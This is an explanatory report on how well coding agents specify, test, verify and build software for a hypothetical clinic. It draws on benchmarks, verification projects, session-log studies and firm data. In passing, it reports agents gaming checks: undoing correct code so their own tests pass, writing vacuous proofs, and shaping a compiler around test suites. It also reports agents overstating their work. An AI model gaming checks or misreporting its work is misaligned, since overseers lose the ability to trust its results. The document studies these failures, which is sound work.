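None of these studies tests product feature design directly. A direct test for the clinic would give an agent and an experienced designer the same goal, put both designs into use, and count the empty slots under each.

Having experts rate the designs would be quicker, but experts are inconsistent, as the maintainers were in METR's study of code changes. Suppose each of three raters independently approves a good design 68% of the time, the rate at which those maintainers approved human-written fixes. If all three must approve, a good design passes 31% of the time (0.68³). If one approval is enough, it passes 97% of the time (1 − 0.32³). The score then depends as much on the voting rule as on the designs, unless people's designs are rated the same way for comparison. Neither press account of METR's test mentions a pass rate for evaluations designed by people.

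Small samples make this worse. An agent that produced a useful design one time in four would have about a 6% chance of producing none in ten attempts (0.75¹⁰). Neither account gives the number of designs that METR's staff rated, so "none was useful" could mean a success rate that is near zero or merely low.

More tasks would help, but paying people to attempt them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of work and easily cost over $1 million. A design benchmark would also require paying other people to judge the results. Matt Putz of METR told *MIT Technology Review* that tasks heavy in judgement are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

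Measuring what happens at the clinic would avoid the raters, but it takes a long time. Say 10% of appointments go unused and a good feature would cut that to 8%. A common rule of thumb for the number of appointments needed under each version, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, is

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where *p* is the average rate of unused appointments (0.09) and *d* is the difference (0.02). That gives

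n ≈ 16 × 0.09 × 0.91 / 0.0004 ≈ 3,276

A clinic with 40 appointments a day would need about 82 working days for the old version and another 82 for the new one, roughly eight months in all. A flu season or a new doctor during that time would spoil the comparison. The clinic would have tested only one feature. Someone comparing agents with human designers would need dozens of such results from each.

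## Checking that software does what was asked

Checking whether the clinic's software refunds the right people looks much easier than checking whether it fills empty slots, because the refund rule can be stated in one sentence. But without an engineer, someone or something else has to check the software, and agents currently often write the tests for their own code.

### When one agent writes both the code and the tests

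An agent that takes "refunds for cancellations" to mean every cancellation will make the same mistake in its code and its tests. If another agent later adds the rule that refunds require 24 hours' notice, those tests will fail, and the second agent may undo its correct change to make them pass.

An agent's own tests are good at catching slips, such as a page that crashes on 29 February, because they check the code against the agent's interpretation of the request. They can't catch a misunderstanding, because the code and the tests' expected results are both based on that interpretation.

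A second agent that writes tests without seeing the code can help if it interprets the request differently from the agent that wrote the code. If its tests expect refunds only with a day's notice, code that refunds everyone will fail them, which shows that someone should ask the manager which rule is right. If both agents assume the same rule, the tests will pass and won't prompt anyone to ask.

### How valid tests miss defects

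An agent that understands a rule perfectly can still test it badly. Suppose the clinic gives refunds only for cancellations made at least 24 hours ahead, but the program refunds anyone who cancels on any earlier date. A patient has paid $60 for an appointment at 10:00 on Thursday.

| Test | Correct program | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| The patient cancels on Monday | $60 back | $60 back |
| The patient cancels at 9:00 on Thursday | Nothing back | Nothing back |
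| The patient cancels at 18:00 on Wednesday | Nothing back | $60 back |

Researchers measure the validity of tests, which is the share that a correct program passes, and their coverage, which is the share of the code that the tests run. If the agent writes only the Monday and Thursday tests, both are valid and together they can run every line of the refund code, but they miss the fault. To measure that kind of failure, researchers make copies of a correct program and plant one defect in each. The mutation score is the share of these copies that fail at least one test.

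*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) measured the validity and mutation scores of full test suites that coding agents wrote for 165 open-source command-line programs. The agents worked from a detailed specification, typically more than 5,000 words long, without seeing the program. Each program had an average of 74 planted defects, each breaking one requirement. In a separate run, the same agents built each program from the same specification, and the benchmark's own reference tests were used to check the result.

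| Model | Reference tests its own program passed | Its tests that were valid | Planted defects its tests caught | Cost of writing the tests, per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.8% | 96.1% | 55.5% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% | 94.3% | 50.1% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.2% | 88.2% | 37.9% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 94.4% | 37.7% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.8% | 78.1% | 28.6% | $0.14 |
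| GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.4% | 74.1% | 19.3% | $0.03 |

The agents were much better at building the programs than at testing them. They often wrote too few tests, and their tests tended to cover each feature's main use but not unusual combinations of inputs. In one program, a planted defect made a search command ignore the second file it was given. Sol tested the command with one file and missed the defect, while Opus tested it with two. Opus missed a different defect, which made a program produce a setup script for the wrong command-line shell. Opus's test checked only that the script was long and mentioned the right commands.

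Unclear specifications don't explain these scores. When Sol could also run a correct version of the program, the share of its tests that were valid rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of defects it caught rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Moving Sol from a low to a very high reasoning setting helped more, raising its score from 31.3% to 46.5% at about five times the cost. Stronger models have come out since, so scores in late 2026 are probably higher.

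The best score, 55.5%, is hard to interpret. The reference tests catch every planted defect by design, and the experimenters favoured defects that only one reference test catches. A skilled human tester would also miss some of these defects. Coding agents built the reference tests by extending each project's existing tests and observing how the finished program behaved.

Adding more models to test the same program helped only a little. Opus alone caught 54% of the planted defects, and Opus, Sol and Gemini together caught 59%. If the three models' misses were unrelated, all three would have missed only about 18% of the defects (0.46 × 0.62 × 0.62), but they missed 41%. Some of that overlap must come from defects that any tester would find hard to spot. Still, a clinic that hires a second model to check the first should expect both to miss many of the same defects.

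High coverage can make weak tests look strong. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* that tests written by three popular agents had far higher coverage than human-written tests, largely because the agents wrote more of them, but that the quality of the agents' tests fell sharply as projects grew.

### Tests from requirements that people wrote

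Most software teams don't have a 5,000-word specification that researchers have cleaned of contradictions. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,086 requirements that developers wrote for their own projects, including online shops and a petitions website, along with the developers' tests for them. Each requirement describes a situation, an event and a result, like the clinic's sentence about a patient who cancels before 10:00 on Wednesday. An agent received the requirement and some information about the project, but not the code that carries out the required behaviour, and had to write its own test.

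The setup with the highest pass rate, the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Codex, wrote tests that the real program passed for 82.8% of the requirements. Only 33.8% of the requirements got a test that also caught every planted defect the developers' test caught. That standard is strict, since missing a single defect is enough to fail, but about six in ten of the passing tests fell short of it.

In 90% to 99% of those weaker tests, the shortfall occurred where the requirement was ambiguous about the starting situation or didn't state the expected result. For the clinic, "when the patient cancels, then the system issues a refund" doesn't give the amount. A test that checks only whether a refund exists would pass even if the software paid back $6 instead of $60.

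Spending more on the model did little to improve the tests. In Codex, moving from GPT-6 Luna to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash multiplied the cost by six and raised the share of fully adequate tests by 5.5 percentage points. Moving from there to GPT-6 Sol multiplied the cost by about five and lowered the share by 2.5 points. The best of three attempts at a test was adequate 8.6 to 10.2 points more often than a single attempt, but someone or something would have to identify the best one.

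There seem to be two problems. Agents design weak tests even from a clear specification, and ordinary requirements leave out things that developers know when they write tests. Egashira and colleagues also found signs of the second problem. When they gave Sol the developers' documentation instead of the detailed specification for 30 extensively documented programs, the share of planted defects it caught fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. Better models and more reasoning should reduce the first problem, but solving the second requires information from the clinic.

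### AI code review and false alarms

An agent can review finished code instead of writing tests for it. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) describes an evaluation of three agents and ten models on 83 real defects from past projects. The best combinations of agent and model repaired 68.7% of the defects and wrote a successful regression test, which checks that a defect hasn't returned, for 77.1%. Identifying the exact faulty lines during review remained difficult. People chose the 83 defects by hand, so the results don't show how well an AI reviewer would do on ordinary pull requests, most of which may contain no serious defect.

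A reviewer's usefulness also depends on how often it raises false alarms. If ten of 100 changes to the clinic's software are faulty, a reviewer that catches eight of them and wrongly objects to one in ten of the sound changes raises 17 warnings, nine of them false. A busy manager would soon stop reading the warnings, and an engineer might too.

Results from security scanning are encouraging. Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview had flagged an estimated 6,202 serious vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of them and found that 90.6% were real. About 28% of those assessed were real but less severe than the model had estimated. The 90.6% figure doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities the model missed. A security hole is also easier to recognise than a wrong refund, because it is a fault whatever the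 business wants.

A wrong refund is a logic bug, which is a harder kind of bug. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as conflicts between a program's behaviour and the implicit rules for how it should work. They rarely cause crashes or other failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best, so progress may not need elaborate methods.

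Agents can also infer some implicit rules. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that works out general properties a piece of code should have, then checks them against many automatically generated inputs. It found real bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, which are widely used Python packages for numerical work and data, though people had to validate the findings extensively before reporting them. At the clinic, such an agent could discover a double refund by inferring that total refunds for an appointment should never exceed what the patient paid, but it couldn't infer that the manager wants 24 hours' notice rather than 48.

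### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

Tests check a program on only some of its possible inputs. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof that a program has some property for every input the proof covers. A small program called a proof checker examines each step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models well, because it doesn't matter if they write nonsense when the checker rejects any invalid proof and the agent has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have a proof from the AI than have people review its code.

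Until recently, proving code correct took too much work for nearly all software. The best-known exception is seL4, the core of an operating system, which was verified in 2009. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), this took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, showed how much less work formal verification now takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. According to OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology news site, an automatic process turned these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then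 proved that no input up to 64 MB could make them fail. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The proof for a typical program of 18,000 processor instructions runs to about 600,000 lines, which nobody needs to read because the proof checker verifies them.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only 239 entry points into the libraries, on a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and a type of processor called RISC-V. They show that the program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or the failure of a check its programmers built in, but not that its answers are right.

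The comparison with seL4 is therefore a little uneven. The seL4 proof took 20 person-years and shows that the code behaves as a full specification of the system's functions requires, which is a much stronger claim than that it doesn't crash. But OpenNET reports that Claude also proved something of the stronger kind, that the code for zlib compression in Linux follows the format's published standard. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in the library libexpat that could make a program write past the end of its memory.

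The hardware limits may not last long. In the same month, the security firm Zellic announced an end-to-end proof for a program on x86, a much more common type of processor that is harder to model. Zellic and its partner V12 produced the proof by combining leading AI models with expert guidance. Leip (2026) believes it is the first such proof published (*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*).

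### Proving the wrong refund rule

An agent could try to prove the refund rule too. Written precisely, the rule for a cancellation *c* might be

refund(c) = paid(c) if notice(c) ≥ 24 hours, and 0 otherwise

A proof that the code follows this rule for every possible cancellation would be stronger than any set of tests. It would rule out the program that looks only at the date, for example. But the software would still refund and recharge every patient who only changes the day, because the rule requires it. The proof would complete verification, but validation also requires deciding whether a moved appointment should count as a cancellation.

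*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes three tests for a proof that software meets its specification. The weakest is whether the proof checker accepts the proof. The next is whether the proof refers to the specification at all, which a simple program can check. The last is whether the specification captures what people meant. For example, an agent could prove that the software pays only valid refunds after defining "valid" so that every refund qualifies. The proof would pass the first two tests, but it would not rule out any refund.

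People who work on verification are enthusiastic about the new tools but cautious about the phrase "formally verified". Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 express one of the company's software packages in formal terms, which led to 16 pull requests fixing bugs. They call this an excellent way to find bugs but say it doesn't establish that the code is correct. As proofs become easier to produce, they argue, the difficulty moves to writing the specification and choosing its assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company that sells this expertise, so they benefit if it stays scarce, but the refund example supports their argument. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technique but also warns that verified systems can still have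 bugs.

### Developing from an approved specification

Specification-driven development tries to deal with this by getting a person to approve the rules before an agent builds anything. At the clinic it might go like this:

1. The agent questions the manager and drafts the rules in plain sentences, such as "A patient who cancels with less than 24 hours' notice gets no refund."
2. The manager corrects the draft and approves it.
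3. An agent turns each rule into tests, preferably without seeing the code, so that the tests don't copy the code's mistakes.
4. The agent writes the code and revises it until the tests pass.
5. If a test keeps failing, someone works out whether the fault lies in the code, the test or the rule. If the rule is wrong, the manager changes it first, and the agent then updates the tests and the code.

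The manager's approval is the only step that checks whether the rules are correct. The later steps compare the software with the written rules, which may still be wrong, although a failing test may lead the manager to notice a mistake in them.

Teams differ in how long they keep using the specification. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three practices. In "spec-first" development, the specification guides the first version, and the code may then drift from it. In "spec-anchored" development, the team maintains both and uses tests to keep them consistent. In "spec-as-source" development, people edit only the specification and agents generate the code. Fowler hopes this last approach will work, and CodeSpeak sells it.

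The evidence that working from an approved specification helps is mostly indirect. In *SWE-Clar*, agents passed far more jobs with the complete requirements than with only the client's opening request, so good specifications matter. But a clinic manager reviewing a draft specification on the first day would not know all the requirements. The survey also cites evidence that explicit plans can help agents fix reported problems and that poor plans can make them do worse. A fair trial would give the same requests to teams with and without an approved specification, then count the faults that surfaced over the following months.

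Turning the approved sentences into working checks may be the weakest step. *CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models write executable specifications, which state the conditions that must hold before and after a piece of code runs. According to the survey, the best model solved 20.2% of the tasks involving whole projects. Newer models would probably do better than that April 2026 result, but Egashira and colleagues found a similar weakness in tests months later.

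One remedy is to plant defects in the software and check that the tests catch them. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes a tool that does this when rebuilding applications from specifications. Human-written tests need the check too. The paper cites 2025 research that used a test generator called UTBoost to find 345 patches that had wrongly passed the tests in two versions of SWE-bench. Agents seldom take this precaution unprompted. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, Opus showed signs of planting its own defects on only 33 of the 165 programs, and the other models did so even less often. A company could build the step into its harness.

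### What the client still has to check

Without an engineer, the manager knows the software mainly through the agent's reports. The benchmark *sudo L7* (2026) tests agents on the judgement companies expect from staff engineers, who take responsibility for an area of work instead of receiving well-defined tasks. Even the strongest agents pass only about half their attempts. More than half of the criteria an attempt must meet concern something other than whether the code works, so an agent can fail by not mentioning a risk or by overstating what it has done. An agent would make a similar mistake if it told the manager that "refunds work" without adding that a bank may send a refund back three weeks later.

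The mistakes themselves need different amounts of help from the clinic.

| Mistake in the clinic's software | What could catch it | What the clinic must supply |
|---|---|---|
| The booking page crashes on 29 February | The agent's own tests, or a proof | Nothing |
| One appointment earns two refunds | An agent checking properties it inferred | Usually nothing |
| A patient who cancels on Wednesday evening gets $60 back | A well-designed test of the notice rule | The rule, stated in hours |
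| Moving an appointment costs the clinic a fee | Someone who knows how the front desk moves patients | Knowledge that may not appear in any document |
| The refund rule works but the slots stay empty | Months of appointment records | A decision about what the rule was for |

Agents already do much of the work in the first two rows, and are getting better at the third. For moved appointments, the agent could ask the manager to approve finished cases instead of rules. A manager who would miss the problem in a definition of "cancellation" may well notice a $60 refund to a patient who only changed the day. But the agent has to think of including that case without any hint from the manager's request.

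## Session logs and accounts of whole projects

Logs of work with coding agents record when users said what they wanted and what then happened to the agent's code. Companies and individual developers have described large programs that agents wrote almost entirely. Both kinds of evidence come from real projects, but nobody controlled the conditions.

### Requirements that arrive after coding starts

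*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public repositories. The developers had opted into a tool that records each session and links it to the code they committed. They are early adopters who work on open-source software, so they are more like Simon Willison than the clinic's manager.

Only 59.4% of the code that agents produced ended up in the developers' commits, and the developers left out most of the rest. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns. Agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification.

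A study by Jiang, Cheng and colleagues looked at one reason for throwing code away, a requirement that the user first states after the agent has started editing files. According to Daniel Vaughan's *The 2× Rework Tax* (2026), a summary of the study, they started with 5,851 SWE-chat sessions and kept the 3,553 whose edits they could reconstruct almost completely. Two AI models searched these sessions for late requirements. The researchers then replayed each session edit by edit, so they knew which agent-written lines existed when a requirement arrived. (The summary credits the SWE-chat dataset to the wrong people, so its finer details call for some caution.)

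For each late requirement, they counted how many agent-written lines the next five edits deleted or replaced. They made the same count at up to three other points in the session where the agent had a similar amount of code in place but the user had not added a requirement. If the clinic's manager mentioned the 24-hour rule after the agent had built the refund page, the count would cover any parts of the page the agent then removed or rewrote.

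The agents deleted or replaced an average of 57.5 lines after a late requirement and 29.4 lines after the matched edits, a ratio of 1.96 (95% confidence interval 1.31 to 2.82). About 74% of the lines lost after late requirements had survived at least three earlier edits, so most were not code the agent was still drafting.

The counts are too high. In a validation sample, only 40% of the lines marked as discarded really were, because renamed files and reformatted code can look like deletions. If the error rate is the same on both sides, the true averages are about 23 and 12 lines, and the ratio doesn't change. A stricter count that ignored moved and re-indented lines gave a ratio of 2.28. Another way of choosing the matched edits gave 1.66, with an interval from 0.97 to 2.71, which just includes 1 (no difference). "About twice" is therefore a reasonable but imprecise best estimate.

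Jiang and colleagues also sorted the late requirements by what they did to the earlier request.

| Effect of the late requirement | Share of 698 cases | What it might be at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowed the request | 48.7% | Refund only patients who give 24 hours' notice |
| Added something | 32.1% | Show the receptionist which refunds have failed |
| Replaced something | 9.5% | Give credit towards another visit instead of money |
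| Removed something | 9.2% | Take the refund button off the patients' page |
| Relaxed a limit | 0.6% | Accept 12 hours' notice instead of 24 |

Only 10.7% of late requirements contradicted what the user had said before, so users were mostly completing their description rather than changing their minds. Similarly, users in Baumann and colleagues' data redirected the goal in only 4.6% of sessions where agents wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of other sessions.

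The study attributed 82.1% of the late requirements to the user's preference, 16.0% to something the user saw in the agent's work, and 1.9% to outside events. Daniel Vaughan concludes that users could have stated the preferences at the start, and recommends blocking agents from editing files until the user has listed the constraints. But a log records when someone voiced a preference, not when they formed it. A manager who types "nothing for no-shows" halfway through may have known this from the start, or may have just thought of it while looking at the booking page. Questions at the start would bring out the rule only if the manager already had it in mind.

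Late requirements appeared in 18% to 22% of the sessions that began from a clean start. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) used a broader measure, which included anything the user added after the first message, even before the agent began to edit. Of the programming tasks it rebuilt from real sessions, 87.6% depended on at least one such message. In 34 tasks that spanned several sessions, the requirements changed substantively in 33 of the 40 later sessions. Counting within single sessions therefore misses much of what users add.

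### What a late requirement costs

The logs don't show that lateness causes the extra rewriting. Users may speak up when a piece of work is going badly, and the agent might have rewritten that code anyway. The new requirement itself also calls for some of the rewriting. To measure the effect of lateness, researchers have to compare the same requirement given early and late.

Jiang and colleagues ran an experiment with 25 tasks and two agents. The agents received either everything at the start or everything except one constraint, which they received in a second round. The agents that learned the constraint late reworked an average of 9.3 lines in the second round, against 0.1 for those that had known it from the start. The design makes this gap almost inevitable, because the informed agents had nothing left to do.

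Over both rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol reworked 4.4 fewer lines when it learned the constraint late, because it built more than it needed when it knew the constraint from the start. The only notable penalty for late disclosure on small tasks was lower correctness on the final tests, at 92.9% compared with 95.0% for early disclosure.

In a second experiment, some agents received a warning that a constraint would arrive in the next round. An agent could use such a warning to keep the code easy to change, for example by putting the clinic's whole refund rule in one place. The warning made no detected difference (estimate 0.16 lines, interval −0.56 to 1.06), so any effect on these tasks was probably no more than about a line. However, the agents didn't know what the constraint would be about, so they had little to prepare for. A warning that "the rule about who gets refunds may change" might help more.

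Late requirements may also matter less than they used to because agents make rework cheap. Baumann and colleagues estimate a median cost of $2.71 per 100 committed lines in sessions where agents wrote nearly all the code. At that rate, the 28 extra lines that agents discard after a late requirement cost about 76 cents. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that builds a product entirely with agents and has concluded that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". The team lets most changes through with few checks and repairs problems afterwards.

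The price of the code doesn't include the damage a change can do to existing features. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, agents delivered 77.3% of newly requested behaviours in their first response, but 11.4% of the requirements that had worked failed a later check. Each late requirement at the clinic could therefore break a rule that the manager had already tested and approved.

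Someone also has to notice that a correction is necessary. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 sessions, some from SWE-chat, for episodes where the agent's work departed from what the developer wanted. About 90.5% of these episodes took extra effort from the developer and reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage, which supports the view that mistakes are easy to fix. But 91.5% of the visible fixes happened only after the user explicitly corrected the agent, and those users were developers watching the work as it happened. Once the clinic's software is live, an agent can still rewrite the refund rule for a few dollars, but the clinic can't easily ask patients to return money it has already paid them.

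### Four large builds

Several accounts from 2026 describe programs that would have taken a team of engineers months or years to write by hand. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI built an internal product. Vasilopoulos's *Codified Context* (2026) describes a multiplayer simulation that one person, trained mainly in chemistry, built with Claude Code. Kartik's *From specification to production* (2026) describes a business platform built at the consultancy Thoughtworks.

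| Account | Size | Time | Reported cost | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini | 100,000 lines | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 for the model | Set the goal, built the tests and comparison tools, gave some agents special roles |
| Lopopolo | About a million lines | Five months | None given | Set priorities, turned user feedback into acceptance criteria, built the agents' working environment, judged the results |
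| Vasilopoulos | 108,256 lines | 70 days, part-time | None given | Made the design decisions, wrote 2,801 prompts, directed the documentation |
| Kartik | Tens of thousands of lines | Four weeks | – | Supplied requirements in ordinary language |

Anthropic's compiler project was the most autonomous of the four. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, without internet access, to build a compiler for the C programming language. Whenever an agent finished a task, a loop restarted it and it picked its own next task. It claimed the task by creating a small file, so that no other agent took the same one. After nearly 2,000 sessions, the compiler could build the Linux operating system for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

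The compiler still relied on an existing one, GCC, for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's. Towards the end of the project, new features frequently broke old ones. Several stronger models have come out since February 2026, so a repeat would probably get further.

OpenAI's team started from an empty repository in August 2025 and allowed no hand-written code. Three engineers, later seven, merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months, and hundreds of colleagues now use the product. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long. If that is right, the team achieved the tenfold gain that Bennett's reading of Brooks rules out. But the team had no hand-built version to compare with, and people writing by hand might have met the same needs with far fewer than a million lines.

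Progress was slow at first because the agents lacked tools and clear structure, so the engineers built both. The agents could then run the product in a browser and read its logs, and automatic checks stopped them from connecting parts of the code in forbidden ways. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until they wrote down their standards and scheduled agents to do the cleaning. The time people had to check the product became the bottleneck.

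An agent can now take a new feature from one prompt to a merged change, and asks a person for help only when the work needs judgement. Lopopolo warns others not to expect this without a similar investment. Böckeler (2026) points out in *Harness Engineering* that the measures OpenAI describes mostly keep the code tidy and maintainable, and that the account lacks verification that the product does what it should.

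The solo project bears on Naur's claim that nobody can write down the understanding behind a program. Vasilopoulos had agents record what they needed to know about each part of the program, and instructions and documentation grew to about a quarter of the length of the code. One document, on how the game saves players' progress, came up in 74 sessions, and no bugs appeared in that part of the program. But at least twice, agents followed an outdated document and wrote code that conflicted with recent changes. Keeping the documents current took one to two hours a week.

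Vasilopoulos concludes that AI removed the tedium of the work but not the need for judgement about design and architecture. The project shows that someone without an engineering career can direct a large build. But the developer was also the client, and recorded prompts averaged one for every 39 lines of code. That came to 40 prompts a day for ten weeks, which is more than the clinic's manager would send.

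At Thoughtworks, agents wrote all the code and added security controls that nobody had requested. The agents could supply these controls from general knowledge because almost every business needs them.

### What the agents could check their work against

The accounts suggest that agents work alone longest when they have an exact reference for correct behaviour. Anthropic's agents had existing compiler tests and GCC. The million-line program that Paul Dix described had an older version to match. Vasilopoulos's project had no such reference, and the developer intervened constantly.

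Four or five cases can't establish the pattern, but the compiler project provides better evidence. While the agents worked through a test suite with hundreds of separate failures, each could pick a different one. When they moved on to the whole Linux kernel, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini then used GCC to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler to compile the rest. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files the new compiler had handled. If it failed, the agents switched more files back to GCC to narrow the search. This better way of checking let the agents make progress again, though neither they nor the goal had changed.

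The tests also shaped what the agents produced. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who has created several widely used compilers and languages, reviewed the code and called it a "competent textbook implementation", but thought several design choices were aimed at passing the tests instead of building general solutions. That matches the weaknesses Carlini lists, since the test suites measured correctness more than the elegance of the code or the speed of its output.

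Other explanations could account for part of the pattern. C compilers are a standard subject in computer science, so Claude's training data surely included many examples. The strength of the model mattered too. On the same project, Opus 4.5's compiler could pass large test suites but could not compile any large real program, while Opus 4.6's could. A reference is also not always enough. Gonzalez found that Claude Code failed to build a working version of Symphony from its detailed specification.

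OpenAI's product fits the pattern least easily, because the team had neither an older version nor a finished specification. Agents there still complete new features. But engineers wrote acceptance criteria from users' feedback during the work, so they were creating the reference as they went. Their users were also colleagues, who could report problems quickly and probably explain them well.

The clinic could build a partial reference from its own records. If the bookkeeper has been paying refunds by hand, an agent could run last year's cancellations through the new software and compare the results with what the bookkeeper paid. Each appointment moved from Tuesday to Thursday would show up as a refund that the clinic never made, and the agent could report the discrepancy to the manager even if it had not thought of rescheduling beforehand. This would work only for rules that the clinic already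 follows.

### Which projects get written up

Companies choose which projects to describe, and they seldom write about the ones that failed. Anthropic sells Claude, OpenAI sells Codex, and Thoughtworks sells software services. Böckeler, who works at Thoughtworks, says that OpenAI has a vested interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Vasilopoulos has no product to sell, but a developer whose game had failed would have been less likely to write a paper about it.

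Suppose a consultancy tries the four-week approach on 20 projects and publishes its best one. The article would look much the same whether four of the projects had succeeded or eighteen. It would show that such a build is possible, but readers would learn almost nothing about how likely the next client's project is to succeed.

Session logs have a milder form of this problem, and Baumann and colleagues estimated its size. A judge model gave the sessions they collected an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. If developers had abandoned 10% of all sessions before the tool captured them, and each of those scored zero, the average would be 65.9. With 30% missing, it would be 51.2. Outsiders can't make the same estimate for the company accounts because they don't know how many projects the companies started.

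The accounts are partly advertising, but Carlini lists the compiler's faults and admits to feeling uneasy about programmers releasing software they have never checked themselves. Anthropic also published the code, so Lattner could assess it. Outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's internal product in the same way.

Even an honest account can leave out important parts of what a project required. The $20,000 bill for the compiler doesn't include Carlini's time, most of which went into the tests and the agents' environment, or the earlier attempts with weaker models. None of the four builds had run for more than five months when its account appeared, and Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know how a fully agent-written program will hold together over years. A company could provide much better evidence by listing its agent-built projects when they start and reporting on all of them a year later, including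 the ones it abandoned.

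## Company data on code written and software shipped

Economists can avoid the bias in companies' accounts of their own best projects by using records of everything a firm or developer produced. In two 2026 studies that used such records, AI tools increased the amount of code people wrote much more than the amount of software they finished. The share of a gain in code written that appears as a gain in finished software is called the pass-through.

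### Code and finished work at 718 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) follows 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Its data come from Jellyfish, whose product shows managers what their engineering teams are doing. The data contain about 300 million events, such as code changes on GitHub, tasks in the planning tool Jira and meetings in Google Calendar, along with records of the firms' use of Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

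Jellyfish reports that the quarter of companies that use AI most complete twice as many pull requests as low adopters, but those companies may already have been faster before they had AI, which would make the comparison misleading. To account for such differences, Chen and Stratton used staggered difference-in-differences, which compares the change at firms that have adopted a tool with the change over the same months at firms that haven't yet.

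Suppose firm A starts using agents in January 2025 and firm B in January 2026. During 2025, A's engineers go from 100 pull requests a month to 140, and B's go from 100 to 115. B's rise suggests how much A's output would have grown without agents, so the estimated effect of agents is 40 − 15 = 25 extra pull requests a month. The real calculation makes this comparison across hundreds of firms and many adoption dates.

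The estimate is right only if A and B would have grown similarly without agents. Chen and Stratton find this plausible because firms spend very different lengths of time on security checks, legal approval and pilots, for reasons that probably have little to do with their growth. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since a firm planning a big new product might hurry its purchase of agents.

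They estimated the effects of agents separately from those of AI assistants, the earlier tools that suggest code as a programmer types or answer questions in a chat.

| Measure | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Jira issues resolved | No significant change | No significant change |
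| Jira epics resolved | No significant change | No significant change |

A Jira issue is a task, and it counts as resolved once its code is in use. An epic is a whole project or feature. For the clinic, "show failed refunds to the receptionist" might be an issue and "online booking" an epic.

The estimates for finished work were slightly positive, and those for agents rule out a gain above 12%. If lines of code rose by 30%, at most 40% (12/30) of that increase carried through to finished work. A gain of 8%, for example, would still fit the data and would be very valuable to a firm with 100 engineers.

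Firms might also have used agents to take on bigger tasks, which a count of issues wouldn't show. Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no sign that the average predicted length had changed. This check can't detect improvements such as better tests or clearer documentation on tasks of the same size.

The study found no significant effect on employment either. It rules out a fall of more than 2.9% after agents arrived in a firm's total staff, counted from LinkedIn profiles. For engineers, counted as active workers in Jellyfish's data, it can rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%. A typical firm with 100 engineers could have cut ten because of agents without the study being able to detect it.

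### How extra drafts can leave output flat

Chen and Stratton attribute agents' low pass-through to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the paper, reports that requests for changes per pull request nearly doubled while the size of pull requests stayed the same. If so, larger pull requests don't explain the increase, and the drafts may have been worse.

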